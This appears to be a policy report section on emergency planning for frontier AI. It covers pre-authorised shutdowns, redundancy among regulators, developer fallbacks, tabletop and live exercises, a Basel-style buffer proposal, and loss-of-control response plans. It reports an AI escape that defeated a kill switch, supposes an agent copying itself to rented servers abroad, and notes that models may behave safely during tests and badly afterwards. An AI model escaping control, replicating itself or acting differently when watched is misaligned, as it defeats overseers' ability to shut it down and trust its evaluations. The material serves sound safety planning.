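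COVID-19 met the payout conditions of the World Bank's pandemic bonds on 17 April 2020, which released about $196 million. That was 78 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency, and the virus had already killed about 150,000 people. The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak of 2018 to 2020 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which killed more than 2,200 people, because too few of the deaths occurred in any other country. Strict conditions made the bonds easier to sell, since investors wanted assurance that payouts would be rare. An AI developer that writes its own pause trigger has a similar interest in strict conditions.

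OpenAI's automatic stop for models that reach the internet during training is a good use of pre-authorisation, because the condition is easy to observe and a mistaken stop does little harm. A government could likewise give hosting companies standing permission to disconnect a runaway agent. Chatham House recommends that governments draft treaties and agreements before an AI crisis so they don't have to negotiate from scratch. Ministers would still have to sign them, so drafting in advance shortens the decision stage but does not remove it.

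Pre-authorising any response means giving up some judgement, because the people who approve it have to imagine the emergency in advance. An attacker who learns the trigger may also set it off deliberately.

### More than one actor able to act

If one regulator has a 70% chance of responding in time, the plan fails three times in ten. Adding a second independent authority with the same chance gives

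1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91

Both authorities must be able to act. An evaluator who can only advise the first regulator adds information but doesn't help if that regulator is late.

A shared cause of failure removes much of the gain. Suppose that 20% of the time some event, such as a government shutdown, disables both authorities. For each to be 70% reliable overall, it must respond 87.5% of the rest of the time, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The chance that at least one responds is then

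0.8 × (1 − 0.125²) ≈ 0.79

The second authority now adds 9 percentage points instead of 21. A third would raise the total to 97% if all three were independent, but the total cannot exceed 80% as long as the same event can disable all three.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook in AI safety. Two evaluators may read the same redacted report, run the same tests, or depend on the same employee at the developer to answer their questions. A planner who wants evaluators to be independent should give each of them separate access to the evidence.

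Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of government institutes could pause the development of dangerous models. If any one institute could order a pause by itself, a single slow government would matter much less, but there would be more mistaken pauses. If each of two institutes wrongly stops a safe model 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a safe model will be stopped almost 10% of the time. Each institute may also wait for the other to go first, so the plan should specify who acts on which day.

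### A fallback that needs nobody else

A fallback is what the planner does alone if the other actor fails to respond. Anthropic's recent measures show what a developer can do without a law. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. According to The Straits Times, the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

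These measures do not yet form a fallback, because none of them depends on whether other actors fail to act. Anthropic could change that by promising, for example, to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days if Congress has not passed a law by a stated date.

How much a fallback hurts the company may be a poor guide to how much it helps everyone else. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

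The planner can also abandon a fallback, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause, and some fallbacks stop working without anyone noticing. Keeping a dangerous model on secured machines helps only as long as they are actually secure, and Westover argues that AI companies could not currently stop foreign governments from stealing their methods. A developer that relies on this fallback should therefore have outsiders try to break into those machines before it needs the fallback.

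### Rehearsal

A planner can hold an exercise to find out who doesn't know their part. In April 2024, more than 2,200 people took part in a simulated attack on cloud computing services, according to CISA's *Cyber Storm IX*. The first finding in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) was that cloud security depends on collective capabilities and shared responsibilities, which is true but doesn't assign anyone a specific task.

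SecurityWeek reports that CISA's first exercise for an AI incident assessed participants' response procedures and how well government agencies, companies and foreign partners could share information. The agency planned to put the lessons into a written playbook and test it in a second exercise. The second exercise makes sense because a playbook written after the first could contain new mistakes.

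Other exercises have put senior officials through crises involving advanced AI:

- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times. Participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response.
- Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, asked 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France to act as Cabinet members in a simulated crisis.
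- Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed.

The ambiguity is useful, since officials who receive a clear warning in an exercise learn little about recognising an unclear one. But in all three exercises, people discussed a crisis without operating any equipment. Such discussions can reveal that two departments each expect the other to telephone the developer, but not how long a shutdown takes, so they are poor evidence for the delay estimates used in any calculation.

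Only a live test can measure how well a shutdown plan is carried out. OpenAI's kill switch failed during the escape of September 2026, and a test in August might have revealed the fault. American stock exchanges now test their market-wide halts every year. An AI developer could stop a real but unimportant training run every month, without warning the staff, and record how long it took.

Rehearsing a plan doesn't help if nobody fixes the problems it exposes. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic, and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. The exercise produced 22 lessons, but the government had fully acted on only eight by June 2020, three months after the country went into lockdown for COVID-19. Each finding should have a deadline and someone responsible for acting on it, and the next exercise should start with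 the faults found in the last one.

### Buffers borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) combines several of these measures in a proposal based on Basel III, the international rules that made banks hold larger reserves after the 2008 financial crisis. The proposal covers the models that developers use internally. A government coordinator would receive reports of dangerous capabilities or escapes and pass them to specialist groups with agreed playbooks. The playbooks would include immediate steps such as isolating a network or withdrawing access.

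Three measurements would determine how strict the controls on each model had to be. "Effective Compute-at-Risk" estimates how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each measured from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If a company connects a model to ten times as many systems, the model's reach and score rise tenfold. The coordinator would set a minimum for reach so that a powerful model in a sealed environment never counted as harmless.

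"Cumulative Red-Team Hours" gives more weight to testers who are independent and have good access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours of testing by fully independent outsiders would count as 500 if they could examine the model's internal workings, but as 100 if they could only send it questions. The "Alignment Robustness Score" measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure. A high-risk or inconsistent model would need tighter controls, such as more audits and slower deployment.

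The slow indicators in the old American bank rules often changed only after a bank was in serious trouble. Mehta addresses this by measuring over weeks or months instead of years, and by adding a faster trigger. If a model crosses a stated threshold in a dangerous-capability test, its controls tighten immediately. Another index would track how fast the whole industry was advancing, so that controls could tighten everywhere during a surge. The coordinator would still make the final decision on that adjustment, which brings back a decision stage when the coordinator is likely to be busiest.

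The scoring would also need a lot of work. A model that recognises a test may behave consistently during it and badly afterwards. And because autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's leaders, an unchanged model would score lower whenever a rival built a more autonomous one, without being any safer.

Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and acknowledges that the American agencies named as possible coordinators have no power to demand reports or enforce controls. Until the agencies have that power, the buffers depend on each developer's willingness to tighten its own controls.

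### Emergency plans for loss of control

Buffers reduce the chance that an AI system escapes, but somebody also has to plan for what to do if one does. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that very little work addresses this, and divides the task into response and resilience. Response means containing the system and then neutralising the threat. Resilience means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an escape does less damage.

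A plan that relied only on containment would depend on many actors. If an agent had copied itself to rented servers in three countries, its developer would have to find the copies, and hosting companies or governments would have to shut them down. The response could fail if the owner of a single server did not act in time. Resilience is more likely to work when others are late. For example, a water plant that staff can run by hand stays open even if some copies are still running.

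*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that governments and developers build strong safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the outset. This is good advice, but these measures are mostly preventive and will not help an official decide which servers to disconnect during an incident.

China has gone further than many countries in writing AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines issued that September set four levels of severity and cover four phases: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. This should save time because officials have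 already used the same phases for natural disasters and epidemics.

China's system covers the dangers of frontier AI less thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues note that existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security, and they recommend that regulators require frontier safety policies and tests for catastrophic risks. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. The gap between the two provides a safety margin if developers act at the yellow line.

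### Questions to put to a plan

The hypothetical developer introduced at the beginning found on 1 March that its model could break into the software that runs water-treatment plants. It wrote to the regulator, heard nothing and released the model on 30 April. The table compares that plan with a better one on eight questions.

| Question | Original plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|
| What harm is the plan supposed to prevent, and when is it too late? | No clear answer | Attacks on water plants, which become possible once attackers can use the model |
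| Whose silence would let the harm through? | The regulator's | Nobody's, as long as the developer keeps control of the model |
| What happens on the last day without an answer? | General release | Vetted water-software companies may use the model on the developer's servers, and nobody else gets access |
| How early does the trigger come? | Final tests, 60 days before the planned release | A cheaper test during training, 45 days sooner |
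| Which responses has someone already approved? | None | The head of security can cut off any user immediately |
| Who else can act, and could the same event delay them too? | Nobody | The national cybersecurity agency can also order a halt, and it examines the model itself |
| What can the developer do alone, and for how long? | It never decided | Keep the restrictions for six months, with the lost sales already in its budget |
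| When did anyone last try all this? | Never | Last month, including a call to the regulator's emergency number |

The better plan passes the do-nothing test even if the regulator stays silent for 180 days. The developer could lose up to six months of general sales, and the plan may still fail if someone steals the model. A competitor might release an equally capable model in June, and no default in the developer's plan can prevent that. Only the plants can install the repairs that would protect them, so the developer should warn the software's makers on 1 March without waiting for the regulator.
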